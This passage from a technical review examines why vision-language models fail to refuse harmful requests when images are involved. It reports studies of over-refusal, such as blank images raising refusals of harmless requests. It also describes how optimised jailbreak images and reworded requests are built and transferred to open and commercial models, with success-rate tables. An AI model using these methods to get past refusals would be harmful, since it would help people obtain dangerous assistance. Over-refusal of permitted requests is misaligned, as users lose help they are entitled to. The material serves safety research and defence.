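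That exception suggests that the adapter prevents transfer, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* provides more direct evidence. It compared vision models on the same photographs and found that no two had similar visual tokens just after the adapter, although models built on the same language model had similar hidden states again by the last layer. When the researchers bypassed the encoder and adapter and optimised the visual tokens directly against the language model, the attack transferred to other vision models. Text suffixes optimised on two of 16 vision models also transferred to some of the other 14, with success rates from 0 to 100 percent.

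The same paper calculates how severe the loss would be for a copy of a model whose internal vectors are all rotated at random. If an attacker finds the most effective small change to the original's vectors and applies it to the copy, the expected size of the effect, as a fraction of its size in the original, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where $H$ is the length of the vectors. For $H = 4{,}096$ this is 1.2 percent, and the effect is as likely to help the defender as the attacker. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, but they can also be much more alike than this. Thirteen fine-tuned versions of a small Llama 3 model had hidden states with cosine similarities above 0.9, and soft prompts did transfer between them, so services that lightly fine-tune an open model do seem to be exposed.

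Not all the evidence is against transfer. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, reported that their optimised images transferred strongly between open models, including to LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Schaeffer and colleagues point to important differences between the two studies. They also stress that their failure to find transferable images with the methods they tried doesn't prove such images cannot exist.

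### Transfer to commercial models

Adversarial images can transfer to commercial models when the goal is to change how the model interprets a picture. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90 percent on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. It attributes earlier failures to perturbations that resembled uniform noise, so its attack concentrates recognisable details of the target in small regions. Changing how a model interprets a picture is different from making it answer a request it would otherwise refuse, but the two could combine. If an altered photograph made a commercial model identify a weapon, the outcome would depend on how that model responds to pictures of weapons.

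Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, targeted models' refusal of harmful requests. They optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B while randomly shifting, rotating and resizing it. They penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and rewarded answers for having the right meaning rather than an exact wording. They also reworded the harmful requests, which stayed in the text. Their tests with and without the image separate its effect from that of the rewording. The table shows success rates against models not used in the optimisation, measured on a standard set of harmful requests.

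| Model | No attack | Reworded request, no image | Reworded request with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

The rewording alone was enough to defeat LLaVA-1.6, but the attack's success against the other three models came mostly from the image. This shows transfer between separately developed models, which earlier methods had mostly failed to achieve.

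The effect was smaller on commercial models, with average success rising from 20 to 32 percent across GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. All three are small, inexpensive models that are now well behind the frontier. Cui and colleagues also left out the most harmful requests. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so the rise from 6 to 16 percent for Claude 3 Haiku means about five more successes. The comparison changed the wording and the image together, so part of the gain may come from the wording.

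*Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports a larger effect on Google's Gemini, where the success rate on one set of requests rose from 5 percent to between 45 and 50 percent. The result was almost the same whichever of three open models the researchers used to prepare the image. The image may exploit something the models share, or the rest of the attack may matter more than the image. The reported rates are for the attack as a whole, so they don't distinguish between these explanations.

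In the work of Cui and colleagues, the images that transferred contained shapes resembling letters, unlike ordinary adversarial noise. Random shifts and rotations produced these shapes, and the smoothness penalty made them clearer. The researchers argue that vision models respond to such shapes in similar ways because their developers train them to read text in pictures. On another set of requests, the restrictions lowered an image's success rate on the model it was made for from 90 to 82 percent, but raised it on the other models from 52 to 72 percent. This fits a conjecture by Schaeffer and colleagues that images fail to transfer because the search has too much freedom. With so many pixels to adjust, it can find patterns that exploit the peculiarities of one model instead of features that models share.

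### Models that turn images into discrete tokens

Some models convert images into tokens from a fixed list, as they do with text. These models still accept images but have no continuous channel, so they offer a way to test whether continuity matters. Meta's Chameleon encodes an image as 1,024 vectors, then replaces each with an entry from a learned codebook. The replacement has no useful gradient, because a small change to a vector usually leaves its token unchanged.

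In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon-7B using small trained networks, called shortcuts, that approximate this step smoothly. One shortcut maps the vectors straight into the language model's embedding space. The other predicts probabilities for the possible tokens and feeds in the corresponding mixture of embeddings. The harmful requests were in the text, and 2.5 percent of them succeeded without an attack.

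With the shortcuts in place, the optimised images succeeded on 70 and 71 percent of the requests. But an ordinary user's picture has to go through the real tokenizer. When Rando and colleagues restored the tokenizer, images from the embedding shortcut stopped working, and those from the probability shortcut succeeded on 47.5 percent. GCG, which optimises text, succeeded on 63.8 percent. The images therefore outperformed text only when they used a continuous path that the real model does not provide.

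The drop to zero suggests that the search had relied on vectors between the codebook entries. But the 47.5 percent shows that an image attack does not need a continuous channel. A better search would probably exceed that figure, because the result depended heavily on one setting of the shortcut and fell to zero at some values. Chameleon is also an imperfect control, because its developers trained it on images and text together from the start, so it differs from LLaVA in more than its tokens.

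The images did not transfer here either. None worked on the larger Chameleon-30B. On a version of LLaVA, they raised the attack success rate only from 8.8 to 10 percent, while the best text suffix reached 41.3 percent. Discrete tokens thus make the attack harder but do not make the images work across models.

Attackers can also target the tokenizer itself. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes attacks that need little computation and change which tokens an image produces, disrupting classification, retrieval and captioning. Rounding to the nearest codebook entry does not reliably remove small perturbations. Adversarial fine-tuning of the tokenizer alone made it considerably more robust, even to attacks computed through the whole system. These tests did not involve refusal.

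### Robust encoders and altered inputs

Developers can also train the encoder adversarially so that small changes in pixels affect its output less. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applies this to CLIP, using unlabelled images and leaving the language model unchanged. Such training tends to make the encoder worse at interpreting ordinary images. The researchers therefore trained two versions, one against changes of up to 2/255 and the other up to 4/255, and used the more robust one in their experiments.

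Later work used encoders adversarially trained on a much larger scale. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports that such an encoder helped LLaVA resist image jailbreaks, whether or not the attacker had access to the weights. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that robust encoders substantially reduced toxic output under white-box attack, and that large-scale training reduced the loss of ordinary performance, although scale alone was not enough. The training images and objective did not need to involve refusal.

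The protection is strongest against image changes within the size limit used in training. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, attacks began to work at about 4/255, so training at that level covers the least visible attacks. But Qi, Henderson and colleagues point out that a user attacking a model in their own chat has no reason to keep the changes small. Defences against even small changes have also improved slowly. On a standard test with tiny images, the best accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 rose from 65.9 to 70.7 percent between October 2020 and August 2023.

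Another defence alters each image before the encoder receives it. Qi, Henderson and colleagues added noise to their optimised images, then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to reconstruct clean ones. Before reconstruction, MiniGPT-4 produced toxic continuations for 35 percent of prompts with an ordinary image and 66 percent with an image optimised without limits on the changes. Reconstruction lowered the second figure to between 31 and 34 percent. For an image with changes of up to 16/255, the rate fell from 54 percent to between 38 and 50 percent, depending on the amount of noise. The defence has to run every image through an image generator, and the reconstruction may change details that the user cares about.

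These images were not optimised to survive reconstruction, and an attacker who knows about a defence can optimise images to survive it. Bailey and colleagues found that adversarial patches that could appear anywhere in the picture withstood added noise and heavy JPEG compression, though the researchers had not designed them to. Like Cui and colleagues' transferable images, the patches contained recognisable shapes and text, which filters for fine noise are unlikely to remove.

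Safety training on text can also help. Rando and colleagues applied circuit breakers, trained only on text, to Chameleon-7B. The attacks' success rate fell from 71 to 0 percent for images made with one shortcut and from 70 to 4 percent for the other, although the model also began to produce gibberish in some answers. These low rates may not hold up against a better search, which greatly raised the success of embedding attacks on circuit breakers in Llama 3. Still, the results suggest that a defence learned on text can work when an image accompanies a harmful text request.

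### Two different failures of refusal

The attacker's freedom to search over pixel values best explains why images optimised by gradient descent get past refusals. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the model complied with only 4 percent of harmful requests when the image was an ordinary photograph, so the presence of visual tokens alone did not disable refusal. The same requests succeeded 92 percent of the time with an optimised image, although they were still in text and still passed through every layer. Robust encoders make such attacks less effective without teaching the model anything about harm, as expected if the attacks exploit the encoder's sensitivity to small changes.

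Having to work through pixels and an encoder hardly makes attacks harder for an attacker with access to the weights. Images can produce only a reduced set of vectors, but many of these still defeat refusal. The encoder and adapter mainly limit attackers who lack the weights, because the same image produces different vectors in different models. The explanation's prediction that attacks through images would be harder is therefore only partly correct.

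There is little evidence that adversarial images work because they skip a model's early computation. Chameleon's image tokens are vocabulary entries that enter at the first layer, as words do, yet optimised images still got the model to comply with almost half of the requests. Early layers might play some role in adapter models, but the attack does not depend on bypassing them.

Shayegani and colleagues made images that imitate harmful pictures, without searching for a way around refusal, so their results need another explanation. Either the models had not learned to refuse such content when it arrives as an image, or the image vectors did not activate the refusal the models had learned from text. Either explanation would also apply to unaltered photographs.

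## Why ordinary harmful images are refused less often than the same content in text

Vision models refuse unaltered harmful pictures less often than they refuse written versions of the same content. The difference was very large in models from 2023 and early 2024. In the best open models of 2026, it is a few percentage points on some tests and still very large on others. The evidence suggests that current models usually represent the harm in a picture, but that representation has too little influence on whether they refuse.

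### Images and captions compared

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography. A vision model wrote a caption for each picture, so that roughly the same content was available as an image and as text. They then gave three other vision models either the picture or the caption, with an instruction to describe the harmful content. Llama 2 7B judged whether each answer was toxic. The table shows the percentage of inputs that led to a non-toxic answer, which Xu and colleagues count as a refusal.

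| Content | Qwen-VL-Chat, caption | Qwen-VL-Chat, image | LLaVA-1.6, caption | LLaVA-1.6, image | InstructBLIP, caption | InstructBLIP, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 86.9 | 5.7 | 51.9 | 2.0 | 39.3 | 0.8 |
| Cigarettes | 82.8 | 4.4 | 22.8 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| Blood | 33.9 | 1.5 | 11.7 | 0.6 | 7.1 | 0.1 |

The problem was specific to pictures, and training on images had not damaged refusal in general. The language model inside Qwen-VL-Chat scored 86.4 percent on gun captions before its developers added vision, and almost the same afterwards.

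To find where refusal of the captions begins, Xu and colleagues applied LogitLens to the last position after every layer. For each word $x$ they calculated how much layer $j$ had raised its probability as the next word:

$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

They define the start of refusal as the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gains more than any other word. Attention from the last position to the harmful words peaked at about the same layers. When they blocked that attention in five layers at a time, refusals fell most if the block covered the layers they had identified. But their prompt told the models to begin with "Sorry but I cannot" if the input was toxic, so the method may partly locate where a model carries out that instruction.

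In these layers, the average hidden state of a picture had a low cosine similarity to that of its caption. Xu and colleagues concluded that the picture's meaning had shifted to a place where the refusal mechanism could not use it. To test this, they added the caption's average state to the state of every visual token $k$:

$$I_j^{k} \;\leftarrow\; I_j^{k} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} T_j^{i}$$

$T_j^i$ is the hidden state of the caption's $i$-th token after layer $j$, and $m$ is the number of tokens. Refusals of harmful pictures rose significantly, and they rose most when the addition was in the identified layers.

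This is weaker evidence for a shift than it seems, because the added vector came from the harmful caption and would have added a signal of harm even if the visual tokens had contained none. Using the average state of harmless captions would be a better test, since it would move the picture towards the text region without adding anything harmful.

Their training method, TGA, gives cleaner evidence. It adds a term to the loss during ordinary image training that rewards the model for keeping a picture's average hidden state close to its caption's at every layer. A model built on Mistral 7B and trained this way refused 30.8 percent of gun pictures and 29.4 percent of knife pictures, while LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model, refused 2.0 and 1.2 percent. Its general performance held up. The training contained no examples of refusing a picture, so closer alignment with text apparently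 let some of the text-trained refusal carry over to pictures. However, the method also retrieves a related caption for each picture, and the gain was smaller without that caption. Even with the caption, the model refused gun pictures far less often than LLaVA-1.6 refused gun captions.

### Describing a picture and helping with harm

Asking a model to describe a picture is a poor test of safety, because an accurate description of a cigarette or a kitchen knife harms nobody. Qwen-VL-Chat may have been right to refuse only 4 percent of the cigarette pictures and wrong to refuse 83 percent of the cigarette captions. The experiment shows that the two forms of input led to very different behaviour, but it doesn't show how often a picture would get a user help with something dangerous.

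Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, used a more demanding request. They presented each of 472 harmful requests to ten open models in several ways, including as plain text, as a picture of the harmful activity, and as a picture containing the written request. Both kinds of picture came with a fixed, neutral request for detailed steps to perform the activity shown. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives the percentage refused for seven of the ten models.

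| Model | Harmful text, no picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful words in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking version | 98.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

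All ten models refused pictures less often than text, but the difference ranged from 5 to 69 points. Two features of the study's design probably exaggerate this difference. Li and colleagues selected requests that models reliably refuse in text, which raises the refusal rate for text. A picture also conveys intent less precisely than a sentence, and a model that interprets an ambiguous scene as harmless has not necessarily behaved unsafely.

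In the last column, most models refused words written in a picture almost as often as typed text, and some refused them slightly more often. These words pass through the same encoder and adapter as any other picture and enter the language model at the same layer, as visual tokens. Arriving as vectors through the image channel therefore does not in itself prevent refusal.

### Correcting the modality gap

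The most popular explanation for the difference has been the modality gap, the offset between image and text vectors. *VLM-Guard* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B fulfilled 15 of 100 harmful text requests sent without an image, and 34 when a blank image was added. In a two-dimensional projection of the model's hidden states, harmful and harmless requests formed largely distinct groups without the image, but the groups overlapped when it was included.

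Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tried to remove the offset while the model was running. Let $h(x, v)$ be the hidden state at the last position for a text request $x$ and picture $v$, let $h(x)$ be the state for the text alone, and let $v_0$ be a meaningless picture. The corrected state is

$$h^{*} = h(x, v) + \alpha\,\big[h(x) - h(x, v_0)\big]$$

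The bracket estimates how the mere presence of a picture changes the state, with the sign reversed so that adding it cancels the change. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and a value of 1 worked best overall. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.53 percent of a set of harmful requests with pictures. When Liu and colleagues calculated the correction separately for each request, this fell to 3.15 percent, close to the 1.91 percent for the same requests without pictures. Using one correction for the whole dataset needs less computation and lowered the rate to 5.41 percent. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two points.

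In this experiment, however, the text carried the harm and the pictures were harmless. If the picture is meaningless ($v = v_0$) and $\alpha = 1$, the two picture terms cancel and leave $h(x)$, the state for the text alone, which the model already refuses. The correction thus works largely by removing the effect of an irrelevant picture. The experiment shows that an offset can weaken refusal of harmful text, which is a different problem from failing to refuse a harmful picture.

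Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested whether models with a larger gap are less safe. In a handful of open models, they measured the distance between the distributions of image and text vectors, summed over all layers. This distance had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' rate of unsafe answers, and the gap after the first stage of image training had a correlation of 0.78. This is limited evidence because the sample is so small. With five independent models, a correlation of 0.71 or more in either direction would occur by chance almost one time in five, and these models are not independent, since several are versions of LLaVA or close relatives.

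Their intervention is more informative. When training the adapter, they penalised the distance between visual tokens and word embeddings, and they compared the resulting model with Liu and colleagues' correction on several benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Only the first set of requests has harmful text.

| Version of the model | Harmful text, related photograph | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful words in a picture |
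|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.3 | 31.4 | 59.0 |
| Trained with a smaller gap | 52.0 | 29.8 | 58.8 |
| Correction of Liu and colleagues | 53.1 | 30.1 | 62.8 |

Both methods clearly helped when the harm was in the text but made little difference when it was in the picture. Results for written words in pictures varied. In ShareGPT4V, a relative of LLaVA, training with a smaller gap lowered the unsafe rate on the same test from 46.9 to 35.1 percent, but for pictures of harmful things without words, the reduction was again under two points. The average offset therefore explains part of why pictures interfere with the refusal of harmful text in these older models, but little of why the models fail to refuse harmful pictures.

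Adding an image does not always weaken refusal, either. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The refusal rate rose from 12 to 63 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12 to 46 percent for GPT-4o mini, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the models that refused more, telling them to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 percentage points of the increase. For Pixtral-12B, an open model, the blank image did not increase refusals of harmless requests, but it raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 48 to 81 percent. An offset that always pushed hidden states away from refusal could not produce both the added refusals and Pixtral's added compliance.

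### Finding the refusal direction in pictures

If the offset only hides the information that a picture is harmful, subtracting the offset should recover that information. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested this using the refusal direction, which they computed from text alone at the last position of the prompt. They then looked at the same position when the model received safe or unsafe pictures to caption.

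In Gemma 3 4B, the hidden states for both kinds of picture pointed strongly towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues attributed this to a component that all pictures share whatever they show. To estimate it, they averaged the hidden states for $N$ plain images in random colours and subtracted the average at each layer $\ell$:

$$\mu^{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{\ell}_{\text{colour},i}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\ell} = h^{\ell} - \mu^{\ell}$$

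They call this centring. Their separation score is the average cosine similarity between the refusal direction and unsafe pictures, minus the same average for safe pictures.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose hidden states have two entries and the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$. The plain images average $(10, 20)$, an unsafe picture gives $(11, 21)$ and a safe one gives $(9, 21)$. The cosine with the refusal direction is 0.46 for the unsafe picture and 0.39 for the safe one, so both appear to point towards refusal and the score is only 0.07. Centring subtracts the plain-image average, which leaves $(1, 1)$ for the unsafe picture and $(-1, 1)$ for the safe one. Their cosines are then 0.71 and −0.71, and the score rises to 1.41.

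But the two pictures are 2 apart along the refusal direction both before and after centring, because subtracting the same vector from both cannot change their difference. Centring changes the angle, which no longer depends on a large shared component, and the position of zero. The information that separates the pictures was therefore present from the start, and only a measure that uses angles or treats zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe would miss it. The later layers of a real model may not have the same difficulty, since their weights can in principle learn a different boundary for pictures.

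In Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B, the separation score was low before centring, but after centring it rose across the layers. D'Incà and colleagues used the centred states in a method called MARS, which strengthens refusal. MARS checks one layer while the model produces the first token of its answer. If the centred state has a positive component along the refusal direction, MARS enlarges that component; otherwise it leaves the state unchanged. The size of the increase depends on how far the state is from the average states for refused and answered text. D'Incà and colleagues used no harmful pictures to develop the method. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the models refused to caption.

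| Model | Safe pictures, unmodified | Safe pictures, with MARS | Unsafe pictures, unmodified | Unsafe pictures, with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 14.2 | 78.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 | 1.3 | 18.2 | 43.3 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 70.4 |

The difference in refusal rates between unsafe and safe pictures shows that a direction found in text can distinguish pictures by their content. A rise in refusals of unsafe pictures alone would be weak evidence, because adding enough of a refusal direction will make a model refuse almost anything. Centring was essential. Without it, InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9 percent of safe pictures, and Gemma 3 refused only 26.4 percent of unsafe ones.

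Captioning has the weakness already discussed, since refusing to describe an unsafe picture isn't always right. D'Incà and colleagues also tested harmful videos accompanied by harmless-sounding prompts. Qwen3-VL's refusals rose from 28.8 to 88.2 percent, but InternVL 3.5's rose only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent. The text direction evidently carries over to video much better in some models than in others. MARS also lowered the newer Qwen3.5 9B's score on a broad test of visual reasoning from 50.8 to 38.2 percent, mainly because the model refused harmless questions.

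The shared component may also help to explain the blank-image results. In Gemma 3 it points towards refusal, but the unmodified model refused almost no safe pictures, so the component must normally be too weak to trigger a refusal. It could still cause one when the model is already close to refusing. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that blank images caused many more refusals of dangerous-sounding requests in three of their four commercial models, while the refusal rate for plainly neutral requests changed by at most 2 points in two of those three. This explanation is an inference, because they had no access to those models' hidden states. They found the same behaviour in the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, where the explanation could be tested.

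### Harm that needs both the text and the picture

In many real requests, the harm is in the image and the text contains no harmful words. A user might photograph a firearm and ask for tips on changing its parts, or ask a question that is dangerous only because of something in the photo's background. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call the loss of safety in such cases cross-modal safety drift. In their pilot study, the model responded safely 98.3 percent of the time when the text expressed the harm and 53.3 percent when the picture did. A safe response could be either a warning or a refusal.

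They read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, half of them to requests with a harmful picture and half to requests where the text and the picture were each harmless alone. Of these answers, 37 percent ignored the risky element, and the other 63 percent dealt with it but not with the danger. One answer, for instance, correctly identified a firearm in a picture and then gave general advice on swapping its components. In such cases the model had plainly recognised the object. When an answer doesn't mention an object, that is weaker evidence that the model failed to recognise it, because a model can represent an object without writing about it.

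Xiao and colleagues paired each unsafe picture with two versions of the same request, one with openly harmful wording and one without. They compared the models' hidden states along two axes, one for the tendency to refuse and one for other aspects of meaning. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the two versions were close together on the meaning axis and far apart on the refusal axis. The models seemed to represent much the same request both times, but openly harmful wording moved them much further towards refusal.

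Xiao and colleagues think the models attend too little to the risky parts of pictures. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.23 percent of the attention to text, while visual tokens with harmful content received 2.98 percent of the attention to the picture. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each depends on what share of the tokens is harmful. Suppose a request has 20 tokens, 2 of them harmful, and a picture has 500 visual tokens, 10 of them harmful. If attention were spread evenly, the harmful tokens would get 10 percent of it in the text and 2 percent in the picture, about the same ratio as the one they measured.

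LatentLens, the method used to find the harmful visual tokens, could pick out tokens for drugs in pictures that the model failed to treat as dangerous. This result is more informative than the attention measurements because it shows that the relevant content was readable at the image positions even when the model did not refuse.

They also tried to transfer the missing signal by taking the average hidden state for harmful text requests that the model refused, subtracting the average for the failed picture requests, and adding the difference to new picture requests. Late in the network, this pushed harmless requests towards refusal as well. Slightly earlier, at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma 3 12B, the effect was much larger for risky requests than for harmless ones. Optimising such a vector further, with the model's own weights fixed, reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's share of unsafe answers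 from 46.7 to 19.8 percent on SIUO, a set of requests in which the text and the picture are each harmless alone.

The share of SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2 to 69.9 percent, so the improvement did not come only from refusing more. But unlike the method of D'Incà and colleagues, this one used 300 harmful requests with pictures to optimise the vector, so the result does not show that text alone would have been enough.

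### Is the harm signal absent, displaced or unused?

A model might answer a request that includes a harmful picture for any of three reasons. Its hidden states may contain no signal that the picture is harmful. They may contain a signal that the modality gap has shifted, so that the layers trained on text don't respond to it. Or those layers may be able to detect the signal, but it is too weak or too poorly connected to refusal to change the answer.

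The first explanation, that the signal is absent, does not hold in general. After centring, safe and unsafe pictures differed clearly in all three models for which D'Incà and colleagues plotted the difference. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports a similar result for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, where harmful pictures moderately raised activation along the refusal direction in the late layers, though harmful text raised it more. An absent signal may still explain some of the failures in which the model ignored the risky object, and failures on requests where the danger comes only from combining two harmless things.

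Displacement has better support, particularly in LLaVA and other models from 2023, whose developers gave them little or no safety training with pictures. In these models, the alignment training of Xu and colleagues raised refusals of harmful pictures without using any examples of such refusals. But displacement as a general explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of Li and colleagues, in which words written in pictures still triggered refusal, although they reach the model through the same channel. Yang and colleagues also found that correcting the offset did little for harmful pictures. When Xiao and colleagues applied another such correction, ShiftDC, to Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate of unsafe answers rose on five of eight tests and fell on three.

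The third reading fits current models best. It explains why a model can name a firearm and then help with it, and why strengthening an existing component of the hidden state can restore refusal. It also agrees with a search by Li and colleagues for individual neurons that cause refusal, which found between 48 and 130 such neurons for text in each model. Silencing them reduced refusals of harmful pictures paired with neutral requests by an average of 20 points, and by 33 points in Qwen3.5-9B. So these models refuse pictures partly through the same neurons they use to refuse text. A separate search for neurons specific to pictures found at most nine per model, and silencing those had no consistent effect on refusals of new pictures.

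Li and colleagues argue that safety for pictures is spread over many more directions than safety for text. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing more than five text directions from one layer had little additional effect on refusal, while the effect of removing picture directions kept growing up to 50. But removing five text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points. Arditi and colleagues largely disabled refusal in other models by removing a single direction, so Li and colleagues' method may have missed most of what produces text refusal in Qwen2.5-VL.

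Gaps between what models represent and what they do also occur outside images. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of safety in vision models, lists several studies that found such a gap, including cases where a direction that detects a property well has no effect on behaviour. The refusal mechanism may likewise be unable to use information about harm that an observer can read from the model's states, so there is no sharp line between the second and third readings. Moving the states towards text helps little when the picture carries the harm, which counts against displacement.

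The skipped-computation explanation is also hard to reconcile with the results for written words, because pictures of writing bypass the same number of layers as other images. A narrower version could still be true if early layers process words in some way that the adapter reproduces for pictures of writing but not for pictures of objects. For example, they might attach typical dangers to words. The encoder-free Gemma 4 12B would be a good test, but Li and colleagues did not include it among the ten models they studied.

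### How much multimodal safety training has achieved

Training on harmful pictures paired with refusals improved safety on the harmful text requests with pictures that Liu and colleagues used. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard, a dataset of pictures and instructions made for such training, lowered its unsafe rate from 61.53 to 0.23 percent, below the rate for text alone. This fits the explanation that models lack this training, but does not rule out the mismatch explanation.

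Training on harmful pictures can easily make a system too cautious. D'Incà and colleagues compared their method with SASA, which trains a classifier on hidden states and triggers a refusal when the classifier detects a risk. With SASA, Gemma 3 4B refused 90 percent of unsafe pictures but also 71.1 percent of safe ones. SASA worked far better on InternVL 3.5, which refused 60.2 percent of unsafe pictures and 4.9 percent of safe ones, so the trade-off depends on the model as well as the training.

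The gap in refusals between pictures and text has narrowed over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 29 percentage points fewer harmful requests when the harm was in a picture than when it was in text. The difference was 8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 6 for Qwen3.5-9B and 5 for Gemma 4 31B. The improvement across the Qwen models is large, even though the newer ones still take in pictures as vectors. It can't be credited to multimodal safety training alone, because the developers changed much else between versions. All ten models tested have at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

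Some of the improvement may reflect caution about pictures in general. Zhang and colleagues found that attaching a blank image to harmless requests that sound dangerous raised refusals by 8 points in the oldest of three Qwen generations, 1 point in the next and 28 points in the newest, Qwen3-VL-8B. Refusal of harmful pictures improved in that same generation. General caution can't be the whole explanation, though, because adding a blank image hardly affected refusals of plainly neutral requests, and the request for steps that Li and colleagues used was neutral.

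Progress has also been uneven. The thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, refused only 50.8 percent of the harmful pictures, compared with 93.4 percent for the ordinary version, although the two were almost equal on harmful text. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the lowest refusal rate of all. Two models are too few to show that reasoning causes the lower rates, and a model may comply because it interprets the scene as innocent. Still, the training that taught the Qwen thinking model to refuse harmful text did not make it refuse harmful pictures as reliably.

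The same model can also refuse most harmful pictures under one kind of request and few under another. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 89 percent of the harmful pictures when the user asked for steps to carry out the activity, and 14 percent of a different set when the user asked for a caption. On the part of the HoliSafe benchmark that combines harmless text with unsafe pictures, Xiao and colleagues scored 92 percent of the model's answers as failures, and their optimised vector reduced this only to 64 percent. That scoring may count some harmless answers as failures.

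## What happens to refusal when a trained link joins two fixed models

When a vision model fails to refuse a harmful picture, the cause is hard to isolate because its developers have usually trained both the adapter and the language model. Joining two finished models through a small trained link is a cleaner test. Neither model's weights change, so any loss of refusal must come from the vectors that pass between them. In the most direct experiment of this kind, links trained only on mathematics problems made small language models more likely to fulfil harmful requests.

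### Fitting a map between two networks

Stitching runs the first part of one network, passes the resulting hidden state through a small map and lets the last part of another network finish the computation. If $f_{\le i}$ is the first network up to layer $i$, and $g_{>j}$ is the second network after layer $j$, the stitched network computes

$$g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big), \qquad T(h) = Wh + b$$

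$T$ is an affine map, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$. It can rotate, stretch and shift hidden states, but it can't do much computation of its own. Researchers have therefore often taken successful stitching as a sign that two networks represent information in similar ways.

Whether that conclusion holds depends on how they fit the map. In direct matching, they give both networks the same inputs and choose $W$ and $b$ to bring $T(f_{\le i}(x))$ as close as possible to $g_{\le j}(x)$, the state the second network would have formed by itself. In task training, they choose $W$ and $b$ so that the stitched network gives correct answers, without constraining the intermediate state.

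Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, used small image classifiers to compare direct matching by distance with task training. They stitched layers within a single network and checked whether each layer came out as most similar to itself. Direct matching identified the right layer every time, while task training did so in only 64 percent of cases for one type of network and 24 percent for another. They argue that the task-trained map produces states that the second network would not normally form, but that still lead to the right answers.

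Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already suspected this in *Model Stitching*, because they could connect a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026) describes a related problem, that models relying on different cues can look compatible. This work concerns similarity, not safety, but it suggests that a link trained on a task to join two language models may send vectors unlike any that text produces, and that good results on the task would not reveal this.

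### Carrying probes and steering vectors between models

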